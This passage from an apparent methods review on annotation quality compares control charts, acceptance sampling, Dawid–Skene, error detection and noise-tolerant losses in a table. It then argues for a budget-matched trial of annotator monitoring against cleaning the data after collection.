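| Control chart | During collection | A baseline and regular measurements | Batches are comparable | A signal that something changed | Problems as old as the baseline |
| Acceptance sampling | On delivery | A random sample and a reviewer | The reviewer judges correctly | A decision on the batch | Biases the reviewer shares |
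| Dawid–Skene | Usually after collection | Several labels per item | Constant accuracy and independent errors | Estimated labels and accuracies | Drift, shared bias, minority tastes |
| Error detection | After a batch or at the end | A model that can judge the labels | The model's errors differ from the annotators' | A ranked list of suspects | The overall error rate, and errors the model shares |
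| Noise-tolerant loss | During training | Extra labels and often a flip rate | Flips don't depend on content | A trained model | Which labels are wrong, and why |

Cost is the obvious basis for choosing between the two approaches, but there is little evidence on it. Software can filter a finished dataset in hours, while monitoring requires second labels, reviewers and someone with the authority to change the guidelines. However, *PORT* (2026) points out that filtering brings back the computing expense and mistakes of reward models, and may discard a whole pair when only part of an answer is at fault.

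None of the experiments by Gao, Chowdhury, Yeh and Li, or Afzali and their colleagues includes a group that spent the same money on monitoring or clearer instructions. They all start with a fixed set of labels, so they can compare software remedies with each other, but not with preventing the errors. The calculation for the six-week contract favours the chart, but it assumes the vendor finds the cause within days. A fair trial would give two teams the same budget and prompts, have one monitor its annotators and the other clean its data afterwards, and compare the resulting models using careful human judges who had worked for neither team.
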